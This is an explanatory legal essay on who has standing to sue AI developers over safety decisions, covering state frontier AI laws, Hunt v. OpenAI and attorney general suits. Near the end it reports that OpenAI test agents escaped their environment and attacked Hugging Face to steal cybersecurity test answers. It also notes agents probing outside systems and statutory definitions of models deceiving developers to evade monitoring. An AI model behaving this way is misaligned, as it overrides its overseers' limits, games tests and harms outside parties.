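# Who should have standing to challenge AI developers' safety decisions in court

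## What standing is and which safety decisions are in dispute

Standing is the right of a particular plaintiff to have a court decide a particular claim. American courts generally settle it before they ask whether the defendant did anything wrong, and they dismiss the case if the plaintiff lacks it. Standing has only recently become a practical question for the companies that train the most capable AI models, because state laws have begun to hold them to the safety promises they publish. It is far from clear who may sue when a company breaks one of those promises.

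Suppose a developer promises in a published document not to release any model that could help someone make a biological weapon until a filter against such requests has passed outside testing. It then releases such a model without the filter. Nobody has been harmed, and perhaps nobody will be. The person or group asking a court to intervene might be a state attorney general, an engineer who quit over the release, a frightened resident who read about it in the news, an advocacy group that campaigns on AI risk, a business that paid for the model believing the filter was there, or a pension fund with shares in the company. A safety decision is a developer's choice about the testing, safeguards, monitoring, disclosure, training or release of a model. These challengers all object to the same one, but American law treats them very differently.

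### Duty, cause of action, standing and remedy

Arguments about who should be able to sue AI companies often conflate four legal ideas. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains examples of most of them.

A duty is a rule that obliges someone to do or avoid something. Under SB 53, for example, a large developer must follow the safety framework it has published. A cause of action is the legal rule that lets someone sue over a kind of conduct. Under SB 53, only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty when a developer breaks that duty. Standing is a particular plaintiff's right to have a court decide a particular claim. A mother can ask a court to rule on the death of her own son, but a stranger who read about it cannot. A remedy is what the court orders if the plaintiff wins. Damages compensate the plaintiff, a civil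 penalty punishes the defendant, and an injunction orders someone to do something or to stop. SB 53's remedy for breaking a framework is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

A government can create a duty without giving the people it protects a way to enforce it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from North Carolina's rules for the state's own AI systems. The rules require agencies to notify people whom an AI system may affect, but create no enforceable right to the notice. Similarly, the frightened resident in the invented case can point to a broken duty, but SB 53 gives her no right to sue over it (a private right of action). Even if the legislature had given her one, she would still need standing, which in federal court requires an injury of her own that the developer caused and the court can remedy.

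The attorney general meets both of those requirements, but the available remedy may be limited. SB 53's chapter on frontier models provides for a penalty and does not mention an injunction, so a suit based on that chapter alone could cost the company a million dollars and still leave the model on sale without its filter.

SB 53 does let one kind of private plaintiff sue. An employee who works on the risk of serious incidents can bring a claim if the company punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The employee can also ask for a temporary injunction and, after winning, recover lawyers' fees. But the claim covers only the punishment, so the employee can't use it to make the company restore the filter.

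### Suits before harm and suits after it

People who have been harmed by AI products are already suing. *Ensuring AI Safety*, a web page by Tech Justice Law, which represents such plaintiffs, dates the first wrongful-death case against a chatbot company to the fall of 2024. The group filed that case for Megan Garcia against Character.AI, the company's two co-founders and Google. In May 2026 it joined in a suit against OpenAI by parents whose son died of an overdose. They allege that ChatGPT had given him medical advice. The suits rely on old legal theories: product liability, wrongful death, consumer protection and deceptive trade practices.

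Such cases can put safety decisions in front of a jury. In a product-liability case, the question is whether the maker should have designed the product differently. Tech Justice Law reported that in March 2026 a jury found Instagram and YouTube liable for their design choices. A company that expects to pay damages for a death has a reason to prevent it. Plaintiffs may also want courts to order changes, and the same group has published proposals for what courts might order in chatbot and social media cases. Standing is seldom hard to establish in these cases, because a bereaved parent has an obvious injury. The parties instead dispute causation, fault and the company's defenses.

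The dispute over standing is about suits brought before any harm has occurred, in which the court must judge a decision by its risk. These suits have no natural plaintiff. If a release slightly raises the chance of a disaster, it does so for millions of people at once, and none of them can easily show that the danger is particular to them. The reason to let someone sue early is that compensation afterwards would be a poor remedy for the disasters that the new state laws address. The reason to hesitate is that a court would be overruling engineers about an event that has not happened, at the request of someone who has not been harmed.

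The two sorts can overlap. A business that paid for a model with a filter and received one without it has already lost money, even though the harm the filter was meant to prevent hasn't happened. Much of the inventive legal argument in this area involves finding a present loss like this and attaching a complaint about future harm to it.

### The safety decisions that law now touches

The large developers' safety frameworks set out how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. For some years these frameworks were voluntary, so a plaintiff who sued before any harm occurred would have had little to enforce. Three states now require them.

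California acted first, with Governor Gavin Newsom signing SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The law took effect on January 1, 2026 (*California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, a 2025 client alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, that December. Amendments signed on March 27, 2026 brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed the third law, SB 315, in July 2026 (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties don't begin until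 the start of 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The three laws cover much the same companies. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and the heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Before Illinois's governor had signed, the law firm Akerman thought perhaps a dozen firms met these thresholds. The laws also define catastrophic risk the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting falls in share prices. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping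 control.

The central duty is to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using a model inside the company. It must also cover how the developer reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house, but none of the topics is the decision to begin training a model. With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

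Developers must also report critical safety incidents. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The last counts even if no one is injured. California allows 15 days to report, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours, as does Illinois. Members of the public can also submit reports, which officials may review but need not.

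All three states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework, unless the speaker acted reasonably and in good faith. Only Illinois also requires audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted documents, and publish the report with redactions.

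These laws do not set a minimum level of safety for a model but leave that decision to the companies, which affects what a plaintiff can argue. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, found that the heavier proposals had failed while laws close to existing industry practice had passed. California's earlier SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, was vetoed in 2024. Drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but the requirement was later removed from each. A plaintiff relying on one of the surviving laws would therefore argue mainly that a company had departed from its own document. It would be much harder to bring a complaint that the document was too weak.

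In the invented case, the developer broke California law if it left the promise of a filter in its framework and ignored it. If it first amended the framework to remove the promise, it may have done nothing unlawful, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. An outsider might be unable to tell which had happened for up to a month. Redactions make this even harder, because a developer may black out passages to protect trade secrets, its own security or public safety.

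Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, and both New York and Illinois expressly decline to create a private right of action. Illinois lawmakers deliberately made this choice in a late amendment, the Daily Herald reported. Akerman considers it an open question whether private plaintiffs could still use a breach of SB 315 to support a different claim, for instance under a general consumer protection statute. Such a plaintiff could argue that all three laws preserve rights and remedies that exist under other law.

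### Who could sue, and who sues now

In principle, people other than the injured can sue in several ways. Attorneys general and regulators can investigate and sue on the public's behalf. A citizen suit, familiar from environmental law, lets private people enforce a statute against a violator without claiming damages of their own. In a qui tam suit, a private person, called the relator, sues in the government's name and keeps a share of any money recovered. Advocacy organizations can sue over harm to themselves or their members, and in Europe approved consumer bodies can sue for consumers as a group. Shareholders can sue over false statements that lost them money, and donors can try to hold a non-profit developer to the purpose they gave for.

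Few of these plaintiffs have appeared in court opinions so far. For *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) searched a government archive in April 2026 for federal court opinions with the phrase "artificial intelligence" in their first ten pages. They found 727, excluded 168 in which AI was incidental, and sorted the other 559, the oldest from 2006, by subject and party. In 217 of these, AI came up only as a tool in the litigation, typically because someone had used it to write a filing. The other 342 were about AI as a product or business.

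| Plaintiff | Opinions | Share of 342 | Common claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, including class actions | 150 | 44% | Consumer protection, privacy |
| Companies | 138 | 40% | Intellectual property |
| Investors | 23 | 7% | Securities fraud, exaggerated claims about AI |
| Government bodies | 21 | 6% | Fraud, including false claims about AI |
| Others, non-profits among them | about 10 | 3% | Various |

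Companies were the defendants in 265 of the 342 opinions. Individuals bring the most cases, but mostly as consumers or as people whose data someone took. Only 38 opinions concern the kind of injury at issue in a wrongful-death suit. Non-profit organizations are so rare that they share the last row of the table with schools, honor societies and religious groups.

Yu and Hutson started from a legal scholar's list of the policy problems AI would raise, one of which was "safety and certification". They found no litigation in that category. The category covers only certifying systems as safe, which is narrower than the range of decisions described above, so finding no cases does not prove that nobody has challenged a release. The sample also omits state courts and any case that settled before a judge wrote an opinion, and a language model did most of the sorting, with a check by hand on 50 cases.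 Still, the opinions differ greatly from what goes wrong outside court. In a public database of AI incidents, 261 entries, about a quarter of the total, fell under "system safety, failures and limitations", a heading with no clear counterpart among the opinions.

Their explanation is that negligence law typically requires harm to have happened already, so a risk or a near miss with no identifiable victim seldom reaches court. When a case does reach court, the defendant often argues that the plaintiff has alleged no concrete injury. If the judge agrees, the judge will dismiss it without ruling on what the AI system did.

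## Why federal courts dismiss suits over future AI harm

A resident who fears what an AI model might do will struggle to get a federal court to hear her suit. Article III of the US Constitution gives federal courts power over "cases" and "controversies", which the Supreme Court reads as a limit on who may sue. A plaintiff must show that her injury is concrete, personal and either actual or imminent (an "injury in fact"), that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that a court order is likely to remedy it ("redressability").

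### How the test became stricter

The modern wording of the standing test comes from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A conservation group objected to a rule that freed federal agencies from consulting wildlife officials before funding projects abroad. Two of its members had visited the habitats of endangered animals in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to go back, but neither had made plans. The Court held that an intention to return "some day" did not show an imminent injury. The Endangered Species Act allowed "any person" to sue, but the Court held that Congress cannot turn the public's general interest in lawful government into a personal right for everyone.

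Later cases made the test harder to meet for people who fear future harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their calls to contacts overseas. The Court counted five things that would have to happen first and held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". Some of the plaintiffs had paid to travel to avoid using the phone, but the Court held that they could not create standing by spending money in response to a feared harm. It acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and most arguments for standing based on AI risk depend on that footnote.

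*Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) concerned a website that published a false profile of a man. The Court held that a company can break a statute without causing anyone a concrete injury, and gave a wrong zip code as an example. It told judges to ask whether the harm resembles one that American or English courts have traditionally recognized.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court applied that idea to 8,185 people whom a credit bureau had wrongly flagged as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The 1,853 people whose reports the bureau had sent to businesses could claim damages. The other 6,332 could not, because the false alerts had stayed in the company's files. The Court added that a risk of future harm may support an injunction if it is imminent and substantial, but does not support damages by itself.

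In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged the government's decision to loosen its rules for an abortion drug that they did not prescribe. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing, because a strong objection to what other people are free to do is not an injury.

### Hunt v. OpenAI

In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate representing himself, asked a federal court to stop OpenAI from offering its products in Hawaii until the company could show that it had comprehensive safety measures. He alleged public nuisance, defective and negligent design and failure to warn, and brought a claim under Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which obliges the state to protect natural resources. He argued in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that federal courts had already accepted such claims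 against technologies with broad effects on society. OpenAI replied that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii barely addressed that dispute. She dismissed the complaint for lack of standing on September 17, 2025, and her order is the fullest application of Article III to this kind of suit.

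The judge began with the wording of Hunt's complaint, which alleged that many professional jobs "could" face disruption, that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture and language, and that they had the "potential" to worsen inequality. She italicized each of these words and, citing *Clapper*, concluded that each harm depended on a long chain of possibilities. The harms were also too general to be concrete. More definite wording alone would not have saved the complaint, since a court does not have to accept a bare conclusion. Hunt needed facts showing how a particular harm would come about and that it would happen soon.

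Hunt also needed to show that the harm would happen to him. He pointed to his expertise in AI safety and his years of advocacy, and argued that Hawaii's own supreme court treats such involvement as a personal stake. The judge answered that federal courts apply a stricter test. She cited a 1988 appeal in which a man's claimed "computer expertise" had not helped his case, and the Supreme Court's ruling in *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972) that a long-standing interest in a problem is not an injury. She also quoted a California federal judge who had reminded plaintiffs that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting" when dismissing their complaint about AI's dangers to humanity in *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024).

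The last problem with Hunt's suit was redressability, because he had sued only one company. OpenAI pointed out that its rivals would go on serving Hawaii with comparable systems, and the judge agreed that an order against OpenAI alone would not cure the harms Hunt described. This reasoning is persuasive for harms that any good chatbot might cause, such as lost jobs or misinformation. It would be much weaker if only one company's model had a dangerous ability, or if one company had dropped a safeguard that the others kept. Taken further, it would also have the awkward result that suing any one company becomes harder as more companies run the same risk.

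In response, Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles, although such rules would have slowed global warming only a little. The judge distinguished that case because Congress had authorized that type of challenge. A person with a procedural right from Congress can assert it without meeting all the usual standards for redressability and immediacy. Hunt had no such statute to rely on. A legislature could therefore loosen part of the test for future plaintiffs, though they would still need a concrete interest of their own.

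The judge thought Hunt might conceivably plead a better injury, so she let him amend every claim except the public trust claim. Hunt filed an amended complaint and a new request for an injunction, and on October 9 the judge told OpenAI to respond (Law360, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). OpenAI gave much the same reply as before. Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) summarized it as an argument that possible future harms are not injuries and that an order against one company would not redress them. It isn't clear how the court ruled on the new version.

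### Is a small chance of a very large harm an injury?

Hunt's complaint was easy to dismiss. A better-prepared plaintiff would argue that the risk itself is the injury, just as someone forced to play Russian roulette has a grievance even if the gun does not fire.

Several courts have found that a small risk of serious harm can be enough for standing. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), the group challenged a rule that let companies keep using a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, which added about 1 in 200,000 to each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer. The federal appeals court in Washington first dismissed the case because the risk was too small. It then withdrew that opinion and found standing, since two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would probably fall ill. The same court had held in *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996),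 a case about forest fires, that the more drastic an injury is, the smaller the increase in its probability needs to be. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court described the risk of catastrophic harm as remote but real.

Other rulings are stricter. In *Public Citizen v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), safety advocates challenged a rule on tire-pressure warnings as too weak. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., required them to show both that the rule substantially increased their risk of harm and that their total risk, including the increase, was substantial. The plaintiffs eventually lost. Brett Kavanaugh wrote that opinion and later, as a Supreme Court justice, wrote *TransUnion* and *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, so the stricter view has an influential supporter.

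Even rulings that favor plaintiffs may not apply to an AI release. In *Krottner v. Starbucks* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind federal judges in California and Hawaii, held that employees had standing after a thief took a laptop containing their personal data, although they had not lost any money. But the theft had already happened, and it affected those employees in particular.

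A suit against OpenAI failed on both points. Two news outlets, Raw Story and AlterNet, alleged that the company had stripped authors' names and similar details from their articles before training on them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Raw Story Copyright, Training Lawsuit, for Now* (2024) reported that the judge found no concrete injury unless OpenAI had also disseminated the altered articles. She also refused an injunction because the outlets had not shown a "substantial risk" that ChatGPT would reproduce their work word for word, according to JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets' copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024).

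Suppose a release adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would kill one million of the roughly 340 million people in the United States. That is 100 deaths on average, which most people would consider serious. Yet the added risk to any one resident is only about 1 in 3.4 million, some 17 times smaller than the risk in the ozone case. To match that case, the release would have to add about a 1 in 600 chance of the disaster.

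The averages also don't show whether people would be harmed separately or together. People get skin cancer more or less independently, so the judges could be fairly confident that someone in a group of half a million would get it. A catastrophe would harm either a great many people at once or nobody. In the invented example, the release has a 99.99% chance of killing nobody, so even an organization with every American as a member could not say that one of them would probably die from it.

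Under current law, the argument will probably fail if the plaintiff faces no more risk than the general public. It has a better chance if she can show unusual exposure, for example because she runs a hospital on software that the model is known to be able to break into. She would also need evidence of how likely the harm is, and some might come from the risk assessments that California already requires large developers to summarize publicly.

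### Missing information as an injury

The new state laws mainly require companies to publish information, so a plaintiff might have a better chance of establishing standing by suing over missing information than over a possible disaster. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of injury in *FEC v. Akins* (1998). A group of voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to treat a lobbying organization as a political committee, which would have forced it to disclose its donors and spending. The Court held that the voters were injured because they could not get information that, on their reading, the statute required to be public and that would have helped them judge candidates. They had standing even though millions of other voters lacked the same information, because the harm was concrete.

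A resident who cannot read a developer's safety framework might be able to sue under *Akins*, even though every other resident is in the same position.

*TransUnion* made it harder to establish standing based on missing information. Some members of the class complained that the credit bureau had sent them required information in the wrong format. The Court found no injury because they had not shown that the format made any difference to them, and it noted that they had identified no "downstream consequences" from failing to receive the information. It also distinguished *Akins* as a case about a law that entitles the whole public to information. Frontier AI laws look more like the election law in *Akins* than the credit reporting law in *TransUnion*, which helps plaintiffs. But a careful plaintiff would still explain what she would have done with the framework, such as choosing another company's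 model for her business.

Even then she would face three obstacles. First, the state frontier laws give her no private right of action. Second, the company could publish late and leave the court nothing to remedy, which is roughly how the plaintiffs lost *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a case about overdue reports on hazardous chemicals. Third, a court could order the company to publish its framework, but her lack of information would not justify ordering a safer model. If a developer published an accurate framework and then ignored it, she would have to argue that its continuing assurances had become false.

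### Why developers can challenge the rules

Companies find it much easier to get into court. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law was too vague, compelled it to speak, and forced it to reveal trade secrets. The next day it posted a limited disclosure.

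California argued that xAI lacked standing to challenge the state's AI training data law, which nobody had tried to enforce. The judge disagreed, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI had complied only in part and plainly did not want to disclose more, and the state had declined to rule out enforcement. Together, these facts established a credible threat of enforcement, which satisfied all three parts of the standing test.

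Although xAI had standing, the judge refused on March 4, 2026, to suspend the law, partly because the company had described its supposed trade secrets too vaguely. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

Hunt and xAI both sued over something that had not happened yet, but xAI was the target of a specific law and could name the official who might enforce it. The Supreme Court wrote in *Lujan* that there is ordinarily little question about standing when the government regulates the plaintiff, but that standing is much harder to establish when the plaintiff complains that the government has failed to regulate someone else. Suing the regulator for inaction seldom works either. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court held that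 two states lacked standing to demand that federal officials arrest more immigrants. It relied on an old rule that nobody has a legal interest in the prosecution of another person.

Judges therefore hear far more often that a safety rule is too strict than that it is too weak. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that xAI's free-speech arguments, if they succeeded, would also call into question the disclosure duties in two frontier AI laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. People who want those duties to survive can take part mainly as friends of the court, who can file arguments but have no control over the case. An advocacy group and 28 scholars and organizations did so in the xAI appeal, arguing that the company had already complied without apparent harm to its business (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, *xAI LLC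 v. Bonta*, 2026).

Even powerful plaintiffs can lack standing, so the imbalance is not simply a preference for them. In April 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed a suit by the United States for lack of standing (*USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss*, 2026). The suit had tried to stop Hawaii from suing fossil fuel companies.

### The case for strict standing and the reply

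Defenders of strict standing base their case on the separation of powers. They argue that unelected judges should settle disputes between particular parties, and that legislatures and officials who answer to voters should decide how much risk to accept from a new technology. If anyone could sue over a danger that everyone shares, one resident could ask one judge to make that choice for the whole country. The Supreme Court calls such complaints generalized grievances and leaves them to the political process. In *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, it accepted that sometimes nobody will have standing to challenge a decision.

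This reasoning is most convincing when the defendant is the government. Hunt was suing a private company under ordinary state law, so no federal official's judgment was at stake. In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court gave reasons that also apply to suits against private defendants. It said that private plaintiffs are not accountable to the public and that enforcing a company's general compliance with the law is the executive branch's job. Four justices dissented, including Clarence Thomas, who argued that when a legislature creates a duty owed to individuals, a breach of that duty should be enough to let them sue.

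Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) make a more practical reply in *A relationship and not a thing*. They argue that if only the regulator and the company take part in oversight, the regulator's judgment drifts toward the company's. The public therefore needs a way to make the regulator do its job, and the courts provide one in environmental law. The possibility of court review is meant to make officials and companies take more care, even though judges wouldn't review every decision. They also point out that algorithmic harm often begins with data about whole groups, while the law offers a remedy only to individuals who can prove their own loss.

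Their evidence does not fit the theory neatly. Two of their main examples are suits by Black and LGBTQ+ video creators against YouTube, which they acknowledge failed largely for other reasons, including a lack of proof that the company intended to discriminate. Those cases show how hard it is to prove what a secret system did, a problem that wider standing would not have solved.

The separation-of-powers argument justifies caution about letting a judge set the acceptable level of risk, which is close to what Hunt requested. The argument is much weaker when a legislature has already required a company to follow its own published framework, because a court can decide whether the company did so without choosing a safety policy. But the federal standing test is the same in both situations for a plaintiff with no injury of her own.

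### State courts

Article III does not bind state courts, which follow their own constitutions and statutes. Some apply a test close to the federal one, while others grant standing far more readily. North Carolina's supreme court held in 2021 that the state's constitution does not require an injury in fact when a statute gives the plaintiff a right to sue. Metcalf and colleagues note that some state privacy laws, such as Illinois's biometric data statute, already provide standing for particular computational harms.

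Hunt gave up any advantage Hawaii's looser rules might have offered when he chose federal court. If he had filed in state court, OpenAI could probably have moved the case to federal court because the parties came from different states. But a federal judge who finds no standing in a case moved that way must normally send it back rather than dismiss it, so a defendant that expects to win on Article III may prefer to leave the case in state court. Four advocacy groups sued five AI developers in a San Francisco state court in November 2026, in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They must still meet whatever standing rule California applies to their claim.

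## Enforcement by attorneys general and regulators

At least ten states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, and none of them had to show that the company had injured it. A state that sues to enforce its own law relies on its interest in having people obey that law. The US Supreme Court recognized this interest in *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), which included the power "to create and enforce a legal code" among a state's sovereign interests. The ten states also filed in their own courts, where Article III's standing requirements do not apply.

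An attorney general needs a law that authorizes the suit. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office claims authority from two sources. One is Florida's consumer protection statute, which requires the office to determine first that the case serves the public interest. The other is the common law, the rules judges have built up over time, which the office says gives it "wide discretion" to decide what the public interest requires.

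To win its negligence claims, Florida must still prove that OpenAI's carelessness caused damage. Its deception claim is easier to prove because the state doesn't have to produce a customer who lost money. Under Florida law, a statement is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment.

The state's advantage over private plaintiffs is clearest in public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers or obstructs a whole community. In California, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it injures her in some special way, while authorized officials can sue on everyone's behalf. Sharing a risk with millions of people is a problem for a frightened resident suing in federal court, but in a public nuisance case a widely shared danger is part of what the state has to prove.

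### What an attorney general can ask for

California's attorney general can issue a subpoena, a binding demand for documents or testimony, before deciding whether there is a case. If the company refuses, the office can ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. A private plaintiff usually has to file a complaint and survive a motion to dismiss with only what she already knows. That is a serious handicap in a dispute over a safety decision, because most of the evidence is in the company's test logs and internal messages.

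A state that sues can seek civil penalties. The maximum is $2,500 per violation under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In Florida it is $10,000 if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. These penalties can add up to a large total, depending on what a judge counts as one violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation and counted brochures and other communications individually.

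The state can also seek an injunction, and California judges treat its requests more generously than a private party's. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the state's supreme court held that if a public body will probably prove a breach of a law that specifically provides for injunctions, the judge should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. An appeals court applied that presumption in *People v. Uber Technologies* (2020), upholding an order that the state and three cities had won under the UCL and labor law. The order barred Uber and Lyft from treating their drivers as contractors. Less than two weeks after the ruling, California's voters changed the law in the companies' favor.

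The usual remedy for a nuisance is abatement, which means removing the source of the danger. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for home interiors and told the trial judge to recalculate a $1.15 billion cleanup fund. Other states' courts are more skeptical. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law does not cover making and selling lawful products.

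### Penalties under the frontier AI laws

The new state laws on frontier AI give officials narrower powers. California's SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, whereas district attorneys and some city attorneys can also enforce the state's older Unfair Competition Law.

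SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers. The law firm O'Melveny notes that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, but that the law sets no penalty for smaller developers that fail to do so.

New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general brings the case, as in California and Illinois. New York is also setting up an office within its financial regulator to oversee large developers.

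Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Florida's complaint puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion, about 850,000 times the reduced maximum. A company of that size would probably worry more about an injunction or the publicity than about the fine.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida was the first to sue, filing against five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County circuit court on June 1, 2026. Four of the ten counts fall under the state's consumer protection statute. The other six allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

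Most of the complaint concerns harm to people who used ChatGPT, including suicides and violence, but in several allegations the state directly challenges safety decisions. It alleges that OpenAI sold a product without adequate safety testing while claiming to test it properly, and that Altman personally pushed out the GPT-4o model without enough safety review. The state asks for penalties, damages and orders against the allegedly unlawful practices.

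The two sides then spent the summer arguing over which court should hear the case. OpenAI said it belonged in federal court, and Florida called that argument "frivolous" and "preposterous", according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). Federal courts can hear some cases because the two sides come from different states, but OpenAI could not rely on that rule because it doesn't apply when the plaintiff is a state. Florida had also disclaimed any federal claim, although one count uses a federal children's privacy law as a standard of unfairness. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in mid-September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

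On September 28 Florida moved for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported that the motion cited a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into or probed outside computer systems. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, argued that OpenAI could not properly regulate its own technology, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). Florida also used Altman's public remarks about slowing down against him, writing in the motion that the defendants had "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

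No private plaintiff has come close to winning an order like this, and Florida may not win one either. The orders Florida requested in June did not mention the development of new models and sought to stop only practices in Florida. If the court granted the motion, a county judge would have to supervise research in California and decide what counts as an independent guardrail, which no Florida statute defines. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

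### The eight states

Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, each in their own state's courts. They represent Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to agree too readily and to simulate compassion, and of misleading consumers about the risks. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes the suits as a coordinated, bipartisan effort. The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages.

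Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models' aims match human values. That is an odd remedy to seek in a consumer protection case about a chatbot, since a parent whom OpenAI misled about ChatGPT's safety for teenagers would gain nothing from a limit on AI research. The link between the claim and the remedy would be stronger if the state could show that OpenAI had made false promises about that research.

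OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children, such as parental controls and break reminders, and that it wanted industry-wide rules. The suits were less than two months old in early December, and there is no sign yet of a ruling in any of them.

### California's suit and the Hugging Face incident

California's suit against OpenAI has much more to do with the company's internal safety decisions. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco on November 16 against the OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit arm, and OpenAI Group PBC, its for-profit arm.

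In July, OpenAI was testing experimental models when hundreds of its agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Mission Local. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only from Hugging Face.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* presents the attack as the foreseeable result of business decisions. It says that OpenAI deliberately leaves safeguards out of its models during experiments, put dangerous models in a flawed test environment and missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state says OpenAI was meanwhile assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. The state bases its deception claim on the gap between those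 assurances and OpenAI's practice, and its nuisance claim on the danger to other people's computers.

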